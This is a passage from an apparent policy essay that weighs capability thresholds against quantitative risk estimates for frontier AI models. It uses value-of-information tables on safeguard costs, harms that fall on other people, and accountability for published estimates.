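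Koessler and colleagues want estimates to inform these decisions without determining them. A company could keep a threshold that seems too lenient if the capability has large benefits, or if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The estimates would also provide a check if a capability threshold was set in the wrong place or became outdated.

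The Frontier Model Forum also prefers capability thresholds for now, mainly because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. It argues that agreeing on thresholds in advance makes decisions less ad hoc and gives companies time to prepare safeguards. It accepts that capability thresholds can miss how people use a system after release. For example, the same model might be much more dangerous with 100 million anonymous users than with 1,000 vetted ones.

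These are good reasons to test for capabilities, but they don't tell a company which level of capability to choose. Koessler and colleagues' approach does, at least roughly. They observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may face other obstacles. It could also make thresholds too lenient if a company dismisses a likely but less dramatic danger.

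The weakness of the middle position is that "inform" is another flexible word. A company could commission an estimate, ignore it, and truthfully say it had taken the estimate into account. This would be harder if the company had to publish the estimate and explain any decision to depart from it.

### What an estimate is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model would add $10 billion of harm a year, and a 70% chance that it would add $0.1 billion. Safeguards would remove 80% of the harm and cost $0.5 billion a year.

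| | Severe harm (30%) | Mild harm (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without safeguards | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Harm the safeguards remove | $8 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Net benefit of safeguards | $7.5 billion | –$0.42 billion |

Without further information, the developer should apply the safeguards, because their average net benefit is:

0.3 × $7.5 billion − 0.7 × $0.42 billion ≈ $1.96 billion per year

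If the developer knew how severe the harm would be, it would apply the safeguards only in the severe case. The average benefit would then be 0.3 × $7.5 billion = $2.25 billion. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth about $0.29 billion a year, the amount the developer would save by not paying for safeguards it didn't need.

If the safeguards cost only $0.05 billion, they would be worth having even in the mild case, where they would remove $0.08 billion of harm. The developer would apply them whatever it learned, so the knowledge would be worth nothing for this decision. The next table shows how the value of the knowledge changes with the cost of the safeguards.

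| Yearly cost of safeguards | Best choice without more information | Value of perfect knowledge per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 billion | Apply them | $0 |
| $0.5 billion | Apply them | $0.29 billion |
| $2.5 billion | Don't apply them | $1.65 billion |
| $5 billion | Don't apply them | $0.9 billion |
| $9 billion | Don't apply them | $0 |

Knowing more about the risk is most valuable when the safeguards cost about as much as the harm they are expected to prevent, which here is roughly $2.5 billion, because a developer is then most likely to make an expensive mistake, either by paying for safeguards that aren't worth it or by skipping ones that are.

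Real studies can be wrong. Suppose the safeguards cost $0.5 billion and a study has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, whether the harm is severe or mild. If the study indicates mild harm, the probability of severe harm falls from 30% to about 10%. The safeguards are worth their cost whenever that probability is above about 5%, so the developer would apply them whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing.

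A study would need to be right more than about 88% of the time to affect the decision. At 90%, it would be worth about $40 million a year, and at 95% about $170 million. The $40 million would easily cover moderately detailed modelling, but not the most ambitious version, which would cost nearly $80 million.

This helps explain why more research could have made so little difference to Anthropic's decision in May 2025. The safeguards were affordable and the possible harm was very large, so the company would have needed strong evidence of low risk to justify leaving them out, and an ambiguous trial could not provide that evidence.

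Waiting for a study can also be expensive. During an eight-month study, a developer that applies the safeguards loses about $0.28 billion if the harm turns out to be mild, while one that leaves them out loses about $5 billion if it turns out to be severe. In this example, the developer should therefore set a provisional threshold before carrying out the study.

The developer also needs rough numbers to make this calculation. A developer who thought the chance of severe harm was 3% rather than 30% would leave out the $0.5 billion safeguards unless they learned more. A quick estimate may therefore be worth making even when a detailed one is not, at least to show whether the probability is likely to be above or below 5%.

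### Costs that fall on other people

The example assumes that the developer pays for all the harm, but most of it would fall on other people. If the developer expected to bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits or lost business, the safeguards would save it at most $0.4 billion, in the severe case. That is less than the $0.5 billion they cost, so a developer that cared only about its own money would never apply them. It would also gain nothing from learning how severe the harm was, although that knowledge is worth $0.29 billion a year to society. This is a strong reason for regulators to require estimates or pay for them.

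The example also leaves out accountability, because it counts an estimate as valuable only if it changes the immediate decision. Even when the developer would apply the safeguards anyway, outsiders can use its published reasoning to point out mistakes, compare it with other companies, and ask what has changed if it later weakens the safeguards. For example, a company that had put the chance of severe harm at 30% would have to explain why it now considered the chance to be below 5%, while a company that had only called the risk "meaningful" could stop using the word without explaining why.

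Publishing numbers could increase or reduce public trust. People may be more willing to accept a risk if they know its estimated size and who chose the limit. But they may lose trust if a company publishes a precise figure that turns out to be badly wrong, as happened with the overall risk estimate in the Reactor Safety Study. Publishing a range and the main assumptions would reduce this danger, although a company might still prefer vague words because nobody can prove them wrong.

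### When to estimate first

A developer should make its estimates before setting thresholds when erring in either direction would have serious consequences and the estimates could realistically change its decision. A long pause or a ban on a valuable model could meet both conditions. The old version of Anthropic's policy came close to requiring such a pause without a calculation showing that it would prevent enough harm to justify it.

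Releasing a model's weights is another good case, because the company can't recall them if it later finds that the risk is high. It can hold them back while analysts work, which delays any release but leaves the company free to decide either way. An estimate is especially useful to a regulator setting one rule for many companies, since the regulator can spread the cost and has to justify the rule to all of them. Ordinary cybercrime is also suitable, because analysts can check some of their predictions within a year or two.

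Setting a provisional threshold by judgement is better than waiting for a study when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, or when a model could cause serious harm before the study is finished. It is also more practical for dangers with almost no relevant history, such as losing control of an AI system. An estimate of that risk may depend so heavily on the views of whoever makes it that a long study would change few minds.

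A company that sets a provisional line should give a date for reviewing it and describe what evidence would make it tighten or relax the safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic named one condition for relaxing its safeguards, a finding that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It could also have stated how confident it would need to be in that finding, which would have given later researchers a specific question to answer.
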